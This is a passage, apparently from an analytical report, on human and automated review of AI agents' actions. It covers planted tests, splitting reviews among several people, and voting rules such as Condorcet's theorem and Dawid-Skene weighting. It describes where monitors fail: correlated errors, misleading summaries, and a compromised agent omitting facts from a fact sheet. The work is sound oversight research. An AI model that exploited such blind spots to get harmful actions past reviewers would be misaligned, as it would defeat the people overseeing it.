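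But planting targets mostly helped people find targets of the same kind. In a later experiment, students searched for both Ts and Os, and the researchers planted one of the letters four times as often as the other. Detection of the often-planted letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. When the researchers planted only one of the letters, detection of the other didn't improve at all. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes that resembled the often-planted letter and didn't inspect more shapes overall, which may explain these results.

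Planted tests may therefore improve reviewers' catch rate while measuring it, but mainly for the kinds of action the company plants. If it plants only suspicious payments, its reviewers may become good at spotting them and still let an agent send out the customer list. The company should vary the tests and not assume that a catch rate measured on payments holds for other actions.

The company also has to keep planting bad actions. If six of 120 real actions are bad, planting six more raises the share of bad actions in the queue from 5% to 9.5%. If the company stops testing after a good month, bad actions become rarer again, and the catch rate may fall while nobody is measuring it.

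Finding a T on a screen is very different from judging a database command, and the evidence from real workplaces is mixed. Research cited by Becker and colleagues found that airports that adopted Threat Image Projection detected more threats than airports that hadn't, and screeners found the work more engaging. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with planted cases caught no more cancers than having two people screen each case.

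### Speed and accuracy

In 2015, Health Imaging reported an experiment on whether radiologists miss more when they hurry. Five radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed, then 12 of similar difficulty twice as fast. Major misses rose from six in 60 scans to 16 in 60, and four of the five radiologists did worse. The experiment was small, and the fast set always came second, so tiredness may have contributed.

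Working more slowly than normal seems to help much less. *Computed tomographic colonography* compared radiologists across 4,862 bowel scans. Those who spent longer on the scans they judged normal found more polyps, but each 16% increase in time was associated with only a 1% increase in detection. The radiologists set their own pace, so the slower ones may also have been better in other ways. This result and the failure of forced delays in the laboratory suggest that a company wouldn't improve accuracy much by setting a minimum reading time.

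The company should measure its catch rate at the review speed it plans to use. Cutting reviews from four minutes to two would let the same people complete twice as many. But if the share of bad actions they missed rose from 10% to 27%, as it did for the radiologists, the reviewers would approve about 1.6 bad actions an hour, up from 0.6.

### What people add to an automated reviewer

AI assistance doesn't reliably make human checkers better. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Li and colleagues found that security warnings often made users trust a compromised agent more, apparently because a system that gives warnings seems open about its risks. The helpful warnings interrupted people's work and were easy to check.

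Filtering the queue may not help either. For a second group in Yan's study, an AI model allowed eight of the 18 actions and left participants to review the other ten, which included all seven that went too far. With fewer decisions to make, people spent about 12 seconds on each, 50% longer than the first group. They still approved 46.1% of the actions that went too far, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw everything. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the shorter queue made people stricter.

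A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, telling the assistant whether it could take each one freely, had to ask first or must never take it. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, but still approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions the assistant asked about. Yan recruited some of this group separately, which makes the comparison with the other groups less reliable.

In the second group, the AI model alone could have stopped all seven bad actions by blocking everything it flagged, but this would also have stopped three actions that the task required. The human reviewers released most of those three, along with nearly half of the bad actions.

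The invented company's reviewers likewise can reduce the automated reviewer's false alarms but can't make up for its misses. If the automated reviewer holds 89% of bad actions and people block 54% of those, the company stops only 48% overall. The company can measure the 54% by planting tests in the reviewers' queue, but to measure the 48% it also has to plant tests before the software sorts the actions.

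Automated reviewers are easier to improve than human ones. In a two-week trial, the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, and Anthropic adjusted it in response. Auto mode's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%, measured partly on examples Anthropic had never seen. A company can make such a change once and apply it everywhere, whereas it has to train human reviewers individually and then train their replacements.

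People still have an advantage when the right answer depends on something outside the agent's record. For example, an accounts clerk can phone a supplier to check a new bank account. People also change their minds about what they want. In the first Magentic-UI study, participants revised their requests after seeing results and disagreed about which ticket prices to compare. For this reason, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect users to keep reviewing agents' work even as AI models improve.

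But this knowledge belongs to the user or a colleague. A stranger on call starts with the same record as the software and learns more only by asking someone or looking something up. The company can test whether its reviewers do this by planting bad actions that the automated reviewer is known to miss and sending them straight to people. Anthropic's testers caught about one in 20 such actions. If trained reviewers with time to make enquiries did no better, the company would gain more from improving the software than from hiring more reviewers.

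## Splitting one review among several people

The invented company could try to shorten its four-minute reviews by dividing each one among several people, as the Hacker News proposal suggested. The way it divides them affects how much time it saves and how many bad actions get through because no reviewer sees the whole action.

### Five ways to divide a review

Suppose one of the invented company's agents has to pay the month's suppliers. It opens eight invoices, compares them with the orders, looks up each supplier's bank account and proposes eight payments, taking 40 steps in all. The software holds the batch for approval. One reviewer could check it in four minutes, or several could divide it in any of these ways:

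| Way of splitting | What each person checks |
|---|---|
| By item | Two of the eight payments |
| By stretch | Ten of the 40 steps in the agent's record |
| By question | One question about all eight payments, such as "Is the recipient right?" or "Is the amount right?" |
| By expertise | Whatever falls in their own field: an accountant checks the tax, a buyer checks the orders, a security specialist checks any changed bank details |
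| By stage | One step in a sequence: some people mark suspicious payments, others investigate them, and others confirm the findings |

The simplest way to split a review is by item, but if four people each check two of an agent's eight payments, none of them will notice that it forgot a ninth invoice. Someone has to check for omissions separately. *SAM 3* (2025) describes an AI model that outlines every object in a picture that matches a phrase. The paper treats judging the outlines and looking for missed objects as separate jobs. On unfamiliar kinds of picture, AI checkers typically judged outlines as well as people did, without further training. They were worse than people at spotting missed objects until they had trained on thousands of examples.

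Splitting by stretch suits long records, because software can cut the record every ten steps. But whoever reads steps 21 to 30 doesn't know what the agent learned in steps 1 to 20.

If a review is split by question, somebody has to write the questions. *VeriLA* (2025) had crowd workers judge an agent's answers to school maths problems one subtask at a time, using written criteria for each. A company could prepare similar criteria for its common types of action and let an AI model draft the rest. In *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026), all three human annotators approved more than 97% of the smaller questions and claims that GPT-5 had produced from longer ones. But a list of sensible questions can still leave something out. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) grades such lists on whether they are complete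 and free of repetition, and whether each part is clear, coherent and checkable. Completeness matters most for a review, because a missing question may let a bad payment through, while repetition just wastes a reviewer's time.

Splitting by expertise makes sense when nobody knows enough to judge the whole. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, give the example of a cardiologist who can't identify a patient's disease but can say it isn't a heart condition. They use such partial answers to estimate how often an AI system gets multiple-choice questions right, even when nobody knows the right answers. Each option belongs to one specialist's field, and for each question a randomly chosen specialist confirms or rules out the option in their field.

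Suppose there are K options, and the AI system avoids the ruled-out option in a share q of cases. Its estimated accuracy is then (K − 1)q − (K − 2). With four options and q at 90%, the estimate is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. Ruling out an option gives less information than naming the right one, so an equally precise estimate takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many answers, where A is the system's accuracy. In this example, about 386 answers that rule out an option would give as precise an estimate as 100 that name the right one.

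The method can be used to grade an AI system over hundreds of questions, but not to decide whether to approve a single payment. If an accountant finds nothing wrong with the tax, someone still has to check the bank account. A live review needs an answer from every relevant specialist, so all of them have to be on call.

Splitting by stage comes from Soylent, a Microsoft Word add-in that sent text to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, *Soylent*, 2010). The system asked ten people to mark passages in a paragraph that could be shorter. Five others rewrote each passage that at least two of the ten had marked, and five more voted out the bad rewrites. Bernstein and colleagues call this pattern find-fix-verify. They separated finding from fixing because careless workers tend to fix the easiest problem and ignore the rest.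 In a proofreading test, the crowd caught 33 of 49 errors, while Word's grammar checker caught 15.

The stages must run one after another, though. Shortening a paragraph typically took 118 seconds of work across the three stages, plus 18.5 minutes of waiting for people to accept the tasks. On-call reviewers would remove most of that waiting, but the service would still need to reach new people three times for each review.

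### How much time splitting saves

Suppose a reviewer spends the first 20 seconds of the four minutes learning what the task is and the other 220 checking the payments. Four people can split the checking into 55 seconds each, but each must first spend 20 seconds learning what the task is, so they finish after 75 seconds. If someone then takes 30 seconds to combine their answers, the agent gets its verdict after 105 seconds instead of 240.

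Four people therefore finish the review only 2.3 times as fast as one person. They also do more work in total, because the review took one person four minutes but takes four people a combined five minutes, or five and a half including the time to combine their results.

Amdahl's law describes this limit. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl put the argument forward in the 1960s, when designers hoped to speed up computers by adding processors. If n workers can share a fraction p of a job equally, and nobody can divide the rest, the speed-up is:

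1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

In the example, p is 220/240, or about 92%, and n is 4, which gives a speed-up of 3.2. Combining the answers takes another 30 seconds, which a lone reviewer doesn't need, and this reduces the speed-up to 2.3. Each extra person helps less than the last. Eight people would need 77.5 seconds and 22 people would need 60. Even an unlimited number couldn't get below 50 seconds, because someone still has to learn the task and combine the answers.

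Splitting helps much less when the task is hard to understand. If learning it takes two of the four minutes, four people need three minutes to reach a verdict, and they do ten minutes of work in total before their findings are combined. A single long check has a similar effect. If someone has to phone a supplier for two and a half minutes, the agent will wait at least that long, however many people share the other checks.

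These figures also hold only if all four people start at once and take equally long. In practice the verdict isn't ready until the last person finishes, so the real gain would be smaller.

The extra work could overwhelm the invented company. Its ten reviewers can work at most 600 minutes an hour between them, which is enough for 150 whole reviews but only 109 split ones. The company receives 120 requests an hour, so if it split every review, the backlog would grow by about 11 an hour. In less than half an hour, new requests would be waiting in the queue for longer than the 135 seconds that splitting saves. To split all 120 and still limit each reviewer to 48 minutes of work an hour, the company would need 14 reviewers.

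### Experiments with divided work

The most encouraging result comes from video analysis, where psychologists and other researchers often have to mark every moment in a recording when something happens, such as a smile. In *Glance*, Lasecki, Jung and colleagues (2014) cut the first hour of a US presidential debate into 60 one-minute clips. They asked about 50 online workers, who were already waiting for the task, to mark when the candidates made eye contact. The clips played at double speed, and the workers finished 48 of the 60 within five minutes.

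That is nearly ten times as fast as playing the video, but the 50 people may have been only about 19 times as fast as one person. In a separate trial at normal speed, workers took about a minute to mark a 30-second clip, or twice its length. At that rate, one person might have needed 96 minutes for the 48 clips. The speedup would be smaller if a lone worker could also have used double speed. The last 12 clips went more slowly, partly because fewer people were left.

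Accuracy depended on what the workers were looking for. In a 20-minute video of a couple on a date, the crowd found all 13 occasions when someone checked a phone, but only 71% of one person's laughs and 65% of the other's nods. It almost never reported a laugh or nod that wasn't there. A crowd that detected an agent's bad actions as it did laughs and nods would raise few false alarms but miss about a third of the bad actions.

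Checking a video for eye contact and laughter is also unusually easy to divide up, because people can recognise both without seeing the rest of the video. Lasecki and colleagues acknowledge that workers never needed information from more than one clip away, largely because of the questions the researchers chose.

Dividing a task into small parts can improve accuracy even when one person does all of them. In *Break It Down* (Cheng, Teevan and colleagues, 2015), 110 people added up receipts, sorted lines of text or transcribed audio, and each person did the same kind of task both whole and in parts. The divided receipt task showed one line at a time and asked for a running total. People made fewer mistakes with the divided version of all three tasks. For receipts, the error rate, estimated with a statistical model, was about 10% for the whole task and 5% for the divided one.

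Dividing the task made arithmetic and sorting take longer, but not transcription, possibly because people were already pausing the audio and working in pieces. Nobody in this experiment had to learn the task from scratch halfway through or make their answers fit someone else's, so the result supports giving a single reviewer a step-by-step procedure at least as much as it supports adding reviewers.

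In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe an experiment by the research organisation Ought in which handing work to strangers went badly. The 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical programming problems in ten-minute turns, passing their notes and code to people who hadn't seen the problem before. They solved four of the 40 problems they started, after spending 48 hours on them in total. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

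One participant recalled sometimes needing all ten minutes to read the problem and the previous attempts. In the longest chain, none of the 41 people had enough time to find a one-line error. The work went better when someone left a clear, self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The experiment didn't rigorously compare relays with people working alone, and the volunteers were spread thinly over many problems, so four out of 40 isn't a fair measure of what a practised team could do. The experiment does show how much of a short session reading can take up.

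A later Ought experiment is closer to a split review because the participants judged something instead of making it. Ought (2020) had experts read a Roger Ebert film review and write a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. Each expert then supported the claim, true or not, with smaller claims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of this argument, such as a single smaller claim and its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. Ought accepted the main claim only if the judges' combined estimates passed every step.

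With the best settings for combining the estimates, this process rejected 24 of 25 false claims, but also 14 of 24 true ones. If the false claims were bad actions, that would be a catch rate of 96% with a false-alarm rate of 58%. Ought picked those settings after seeing the results, and other settings did much worse. With one of them, the process accepted nine false claims and still rejected 12 true ones.

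It also took a lot of labor. Ought collected about 32 judgments for each of these claims, even though the text in question fits on a page and the experts had to read all of it anyway to build the arguments. Ought was exploring whether the approach could eventually work for material too long for anyone to read, not trying to be efficient, but that much labor would be hard to justify for a four-minute review.

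### Harms that appear only in the whole

Ought examined the nine false claims that got through and found that the judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them. Some quotations were also misleading out of context. One claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The rest of the film review made it fairly clear that they were immature adults, but the clues were too scattered for any short quotation to show this.

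Soylent had a milder version of the same problem. One technical sentence described two items, each with its name in brackets. One worker shortened the first by removing the name, while another shortened the second by removing the description. Neither could have known that the edits wouldn't match.

The consequences could be worse in a payment review. Suppose the company's agents may pay a supplier up to $10,000 a month without a director's approval, and four of the eight invoices are from one supplier, for $2,900 each. If the company splits the batch by item and each of the four reviewers happens to get one of these invoices, each will see an ordinary payment well below the limit, even though the four payments total $11,600.

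Splitting by question would probably expose this, because the person checking the amounts sees all eight payments. But it can hide other problems. One reviewer might notice that a supplier has just changed its bank account, and another that the same supplier's invoice is twice its usual size. Either can happen for innocent reasons, but someone who noticed both would probably suspect fraud.

The company should have software add up the payments to a supplier before anyone starts a review. But software can only check the limits and combinations that somebody thought of in advance. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks Anthropic's Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks, and a single click looks the same in both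 cases.

Even a person who knows that a whole task is harmful may struggle to say which steps are. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) faced this problem when labelling the steps of malicious tasks to train a detector. Labelling every step as harmful would have made the detector less useful for deciding when to intervene, but labelling the preparations as harmless would have understated their risk. The researchers labelled only the steps that directly carried out an attack, and warned that the others weren't necessarily safe. A reviewer who receives only a stretch of preparations has the same difficulty, and doesn't know that the task is malicious. *AgentCanary* (2026) similarly notes that a single command, viewed alone, shows neither the reasoning that led to it nor its effect on the system.

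Other mistakes lie in the connection between two steps. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people checked finished agent tasks and had the most difficulty with one that involved updating a spreadsheet of reviews. The agent had read the existing reviews but hadn't used them to filter out the old ones. A reviewer who saw only one of those steps might well have found nothing wrong.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives another example. A web agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several requirements. Its search filters looked reasonable, and a human annotator initially missed that a cheaper car was still visible in the results, until an AI checker pointed it out. The annotator had access to the whole record, so giving one person the whole review doesn't guarantee that they will connect its parts. But a reviewer who saw only the filters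 couldn't have noticed the cheaper car.

### Overlaps, fact sheets and a reader of the whole

One remedy is to let the parts overlap, which works well when a problem crosses the boundary between two neighbouring parts. In Glance, allowing for a gap of less than a second at the edges was enough to recognise every event that a cut had divided, though there were very few such events. For an agent's record, each reviewer could also read the last few steps of the part before theirs.

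Overlap is much less useful when the harm is spread over many parts. For every pair of payments to be seen together by at least one reviewer, the company would need six reviewers, each checking half of the batch. The review would take 160 seconds, including the combining step, and the reviewers would do a total of 13 minutes of work before that step. Even then, each reviewer would see only two of the four payments to the same supplier, for a total of $5,800.

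A shared fact sheet deals with this case better. Before starting on their parts, all the reviewers read a short page of facts about the whole task: what the user asked for, which limits apply, how much each supplier would receive in total and which bank details have changed. *Context Trees* (Verroios and Bernstein, 2014) provides good evidence that summaries help people judge parts. Online workers rated how important each scene was in a 4,000-word story and a 100-minute film. To create the summaries, workers summarized small pieces, then combined these step by step into summaries of larger ones. People who rated scenes with these summaries were nearly as accurate as people who had read or watched everything, and much more accurate than people who saw only separate segments.

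But Verroios and Bernstein weren't trying to give an answer within seconds. If a person has to write the fact sheet before the review starts, the agent waits for that too. An AI model can write it faster, or keep it up to date while the agent works. Sumers and colleagues used Claude to summarise individual interactions, then to summarise those summaries to reveal patterns such as click farms. Staff who compared the individual summaries with the originals rated 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough for judging harm. But a fact sheet may depend on several summaries. If it draws on ten, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one isn't accurate enough is about one in three.

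Summaries also help automated reviewers. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025), AI models monitoring other agents were right only 77% of the time on average, and summarising the record in layers improved this by up to 13%.

A fact sheet also creates a new risk, because a mistake in it misleads all the reviewers at once. If the agent writes the sheet, an attacker who has taken over the agent can leave out the fact that would have exposed the attack, so the company should build the sheet from logs of the agent's actions. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) proposes a similar display, which connects evidence of an agent's actions to the user's requirements and to the possible consequences, and illustrates it on five real research tasks. Even a clear display may not be enough, as the Magentic-UI checklist showed.

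The company could instead ask a fifth person to look at the whole while the other four check their parts. If this person does a full review, the agent waits four minutes, as it did before the split. If they spend only 75 seconds looking for connections between the payments, the verdict comes no later than it would without them. Sumers and colleagues describe a sensible method for a short review, in which reviewers read the overall summary first and, if it looked worrying, checked the interactions it cited and a random sample of others.

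Nobody seems to have tested how many bad actions a 75-second reader would catch. People in the Magentic-UI study missed about half of the wrong answers even with nearly four minutes per task, which suggests that a 75-second reader might miss many too. The company could measure this by planting batches of payments that are each acceptable alone but bad in combination.

The costs compare as follows, if reading a fact sheet takes each reviewer ten seconds and writing one by hand takes a minute:

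| Arrangement | Time until the verdict | Speed-up | Total work before combining |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 240 seconds | 1 | 4 minutes |
| Four parts | 105 seconds | 2.3 | 5 minutes |
| Six overlapping halves | 160 seconds | 1.5 | 13 minutes |
| Four parts, fact sheet by software | 115 seconds | 2.1 | 5.7 minutes |
| Four parts, fact sheet by a person | 175 seconds | 1.4 | 6.7 minutes |
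| Four parts and a 75-second reader of the whole | 105 seconds | 2.3 | 6.3 minutes |

The software-generated fact sheet looks like the best value, and having one person also read the whole would add little more than a minute of work. With both, a verdict would take about 115 seconds, still less than half the original time, but the company would be relying on an AI model's summary and one person's quick look to catch anything that spans several parts.

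### When to split

A review is worth splitting if people can check the parts independently, if they need little shared context, and if the verdict follows from their separate answers. An email to 5,000 customers usually qualifies. One person can check the recipient list, another the text, another the links and another the prices. Each needs to know only what the email is for, and if any of them finds a serious mistake, the agent shouldn't send it.

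The review of a database table's deletion shouldn't be split, because the decision depends almost entirely on whether anyone still needs the table, and reviewers can't divide that question among themselves. The company would do better to reach the one person who knows. A settings change on an unfamiliar system is also a poor candidate for splitting, because reviewers would spend most of their time understanding the system, and each additional reviewer would have to repeat that work.

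Some actions become suitable for splitting if the agent presents them differently. After a controlled experiment on how developers review code changes, di Biase and colleagues (2018) recommended that programmers keep changes with different purposes separate. Similarly, an agent that needs to pay eight suppliers and update their contact details could submit the payments as one request and the updates as another. It shouldn't divide the payments into eight requests, because then even someone who reviewed all eight wouldn't see the total.

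The company should also compare catch rates before it relies on splitting reviews. It can plant the same bad actions in whole and divided reviews, including some that can't be detected from any single part. If divided reviews catch noticeably fewer, the 135 seconds saved may not be worth it. If they catch as many, the company can still split only the reviews where the agent's wait matters most. Splitting 30 of the 120 requests an hour into four plain parts would add 45 minutes of work each hour, slightly less than one more reviewer could handle under the company's workload limit.

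## Combining the reviewers' verdicts

When several people review an action, the company needs a rule for turning their answers into one verdict. The right rule depends on whether they checked different parts of the action or all checked the same thing.

When reviewers check different parts of an agent's work, one refusal should be enough to hold the part it applies to. Suppose four people each check two of an agent's eight payments, and one of them finds a wrong account number. The other three never saw that payment, so a majority vote would release it even though the only person who checked it refused it. The company may still be able to release the other payments.

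Voting question by question can also approve a payment that every reviewer would have refused. Suppose three people each check a payment's recipient, amount and authorisation, and each finds a fault with a different one. Every question then gets two approvals and one objection, so a majority on each question clears the payment. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox. The company can avoid it by asking each person for an overall verdict.

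### Three rules for several verdicts on the same action

If several people review the same action, the company could follow the majority, let any one of them block it, or send disagreements to someone more senior. Assume for now that reviewers err independently, so one person's miss doesn't make another's more likely. If each reviewer catches a fraction c of bad actions, a majority of three catches 3c²(1 − c) + c³ of them. If any one of n reviewers can block an action, they catch 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ.

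In Anthropic's test, people refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. A majority of three such people would catch about 5%, which is worse than one person, because two of them would have to notice the same danger. If any one of the three could block a command, they would catch about 35%. Under that rule, matching the 89% that Claude Code's auto mode caught would take 15 or 16 people.

Those extra people would also stop many harmless actions. Assuming each reviewer wrongly blocks 3% of harmless actions, at least one of 16 reviewers would object to about 39% of them. The invented company's queue, where 114 of the 120 held actions are harmless, would produce 44 false alarms an hour. Each action would take 64 minutes of reviewers' time, and with each reviewer limited to 12 reviews an hour, the company would need 160 reviewers instead of ten.

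Better reviewers change the comparison. The table adds reviewers who catch 54% of bad actions, the rate in the controlled Magentic-UI study, and reviewers who catch 80%. The senior reviewer in the third row catches 95% of the bad actions they see, and every reviewer has a false-alarm rate of 3%.

| Rule | Catch rate if each catches 13.6% | If each catches 54% | If each catches 80% | False-alarm rate |
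|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 13.6% | 54% | 80% | 3% |
| Majority of three | 5.0% | 56% | 90% | 0.3% |
| Two reviewers, with a senior settling disagreements | 24% | 76% | 94% | 0.3% |
| Either of two can block | 25% | 79% | 96% | 5.9% |
| Any of three can block | 35% | 90% | 99% | 8.7% |
| Any of 16 can block | 90% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 39% |

A majority vote among three reviewers halves the share of bad actions that get through and nearly eliminates false alarms when each reviewer catches 80% of bad actions. When each catches only 54%, the vote barely improves the catch rate but still triples the work.

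Sending disagreements to a senior reviewer looks like the best choice for reviewers of middling ability. It catches nearly as much as letting either of two reviewers block an action, with far fewer false alarms. With the 54% reviewers, about ten of the company's 120 requests an hour would go to the senior, who would need about 38 minutes to review them. The company would also need 20 ordinary reviewers instead of ten. But the senior never sees an action that both reviewers approve. If each reviewer catches only 13.6% of bad actions, both will approve 75% of them, so even a perfect senior couldn't raise the combined catch rate above 25%.

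### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the general principle in his 1785 jury theorem, which covers a group choosing between two answers by majority vote. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and they vote independently, a larger group is more likely to be right, and its chance of error approaches zero as it grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls these two conditions competence and independence. If each voter is more likely to be wrong, adding voters makes the group more likely to be wrong too.

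For a review service, competence has to mean catching more than half of bad actions. Accuracy across the whole queue is misleading because most actions are harmless. If 5% of actions are bad, reviewers who catch 13.6% of them and wrongly block 3% of the rest judge about 93% of all actions correctly. Taking the majority verdict of three such reviewers raises accuracy to about 95% but lowers the catch rate from 13.6% to 5%.

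A reviewer may also be competent on one type of action and not on another. Someone who catches most suspicious payments may miss most dangerous database commands, so a majority vote could improve decisions about payments but worsen those about commands. The company should use its planted tests to choose a rule for each type of action.

### Why reviewers make the same mistakes

It is hard to make reviewers' errors independent, because reviewers usually look at the same screen. Suppose each of three reviewers catches 80% of bad actions. If their errors are independent and any one of them can block an action, together they catch over 99%. But if they all miss the same 20%, together they still catch only 80%, and adding reviewers who miss the same actions would not help.

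Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that Condorcet's independence condition requires jurors' votes to have nothing in common except the truth about the defendant. Jurors in a courtroom also share a body of evidence, and if it is misleading, adding jurors won't correct it. Showing reviewers more of the record might make each of them more competent, but they would still share whatever is wrong with it. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that competence and independence are fundamentally in tension, and they doubt that even huge groups are infallible.

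Approval prompts can create this problem even without an attacker. In 31 of the 290 reports of file damage in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the user had approved a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to their files. One such command runs a Python setup script, which looks routine but can hide any operation. Ten reviewers who see only the command have no more information than one. An attacker could also exploit this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates harmless-looking summaries designed to exploit reviewers' trust in automation.

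The most precise measurements of shared mistakes come from AI reviewers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models from seven model families judge pairs of sentences, for example whether one followed from the other or contradicted it. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

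Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, r was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The panel was right 72% of the time, and independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. When the judges were unanimous, they were still wrong 9% of the time, so agreement among reviewers is weaker evidence of a correct verdict than it seems.

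Larger panels have the same problem. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 AI judges were worth only about two votes when scored simply as right or wrong. Replacing one or two strong but redundant judges with weaker ones that made different mistakes slightly improved the accuracy of small panels. A company may therefore gain more from adding a reviewer who has a different background or consults different records than from adding one who closely resembles its best reviewer.

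A panel can still be useful when its members' errors overlap. In *SynthAVE* (2026), the errors of 21 AI judges were more correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34). Together the judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed every one of them. In Kohli's tests, by contrast, the best single judge did about as well as the panel on one dataset and clearly better on two others.

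People's errors seem to overlap less. Kohli puts the human figure at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset. If the correlation between an on-call service's reviewers were 0.2, three reviewers would be equivalent to 2.1 independent ones and ten to 3.6, and adding more would never raise the figure above five.

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) comes closer to a real double check. Participants searched 320 blurry images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E, which appeared in 10% of them. People working alone found 39.8% of the letters. Pairs who searched separately, without seeing each other's marks, together found 70.9%. Two independent people as good as the solo searchers would have found about 64% between them.

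The pairs beat that prediction because each member did slightly better than the solo searchers, perhaps by chance. Two independent searchers with the members' scores would have found about 73%, so the members' misses overlapped only a little. False alarms rose from 1.6 to 3.0 per 320 images. But the letter was visible to anyone who looked in the right place, and no reviewer can see an account number that the display leaves out.

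People and software can also miss the same things. Anthropic's testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, but would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of auto mode's. The overlap was modest overall, with a correlation of about 0.09, but it made people less helpful on the commands auto mode misses, where the company would need them.

### Giving reliable reviewers more weight

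A majority vote gives a careful reviewer and a careless one equal weight. According to *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing* (2016), this is the best method only if all reviewers are equally reliable. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates reviewers' reliability from their answers, without knowing which are right.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara all review the same 200 actions. Provisionally, the method can treat an action as bad if at least two of them blocked it. This gives 20 bad actions:

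| Who blocked it | Number of actions |
|---|---|
| All three | 8 |
| Ana and Ben | 8 |
| Ana and Cara | 2 |
| Ben and Cara | 2 |

Ana and Ben each blocked 18 of these 20, for an estimated catch rate of 90%, while Cara blocked 12, or 60%. Of the 180 actions provisionally treated as harmless, Ana and Ben each blocked nine, or 5%, and Cara blocked 36, or 20%.

The next step uses these rates to reconsider each action. For one that Ben and Cara blocked and Ana approved, the odds that it is bad are:

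(20/180) × (0.10/0.95) × (0.90/0.05) × (0.60/0.20) ≈ 0.63

The first fraction gives the odds that the action is bad before anyone votes. The others compare how often Ana approves, Ben blocks and Cara blocks on bad actions with how often they do so on harmless ones. The resulting odds of 0.63 mean the action has about a 39% probability of being bad. If Ana and Ben block and Cara approves, that probability is 95%, although a majority vote would treat the two cases the same.

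The method then re-estimates each reviewer's rates from the new probabilities, recalculates the probabilities from the new rates, and repeats until they settle. In this example, a second round lowers the 39% to 30%. The company can block an action even if it is probably harmless. If approving a bad payment costs 20 times as much as blocking a harmless one, it should block any payment with more than about a 5% chance of being bad.

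The method's weakness is that it infers reliability from agreement. *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification* (2016) shows that reviewers' reliability can't be recovered from their answers alone unless they are mostly right. Otherwise, the same pattern of answers could come from good reviewers or from bad ones with the truth reversed. If nine careless people approve a dangerous command and one careful person blocks it, the method may treat the correct block as a false alarm and give the careful person less weight next time. Planted tests avoid this because the company knows the right answers. The company could set the initial weights from these tests and refine the weights between tests with Dawid and Skene's method.

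Weighting also can't recover information that no reviewer had. In Kohli's experiments, Dawid and Skene's method and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the AI panels and independent judges.

### Adding reviewers only after a disagreement

The company could start with two reviewers for each action and add more only when they disagree. *Theoretical Foundations of δ-margin Majority Voting for Quality Assurance* (Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis, 2021) analyses a rule of collecting votes until one verdict leads by a fixed margin, δ. If each vote is right with probability p, and φ = p/(1 − p), the chance that the final verdict is right is φ^δ / (1 + φ^δ).

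With reviewers who are right 80% of the time and a margin of two, the verdict is right 94.1% of the time and takes an average of 2.9 votes. A majority of five is about equally accurate but needs five votes. Harmless actions take even fewer votes on average, because the first two reviewers usually agree. If reviewers catch 80% of harmful actions and raise false alarms on 3% of harmless ones, the company's 120 requests would need about 260 reviews an hour, compared with 600 for a majority of five.

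This saving can delay the agent. The first two people can work simultaneously, but if they disagree, the agent must wait at least four more minutes for another pair. With these reviewers, 32% of bad actions need a second pair, and about 10% need a third or more, so the agent waits at least 12 minutes. Only 6% of harmless actions need a second pair. The delays therefore mostly affect actions that should be delayed, although a harmless payment may still be late if reviewers disagree about it.

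The rule also depends on Condorcet's conditions. At a catch rate of 13.6%, requiring a margin of two would catch only 2.4% of bad actions. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis assume that people vote without seeing earlier votes, because otherwise a mistaken first vote could influence the rest. They also note that the two verdicts can have different margins, such as three votes to flag a bank account for money laundering and one to dismiss the alert. A company that worries more about bad actions than false alarms could instead require a larger margin to approve an action than to block it.

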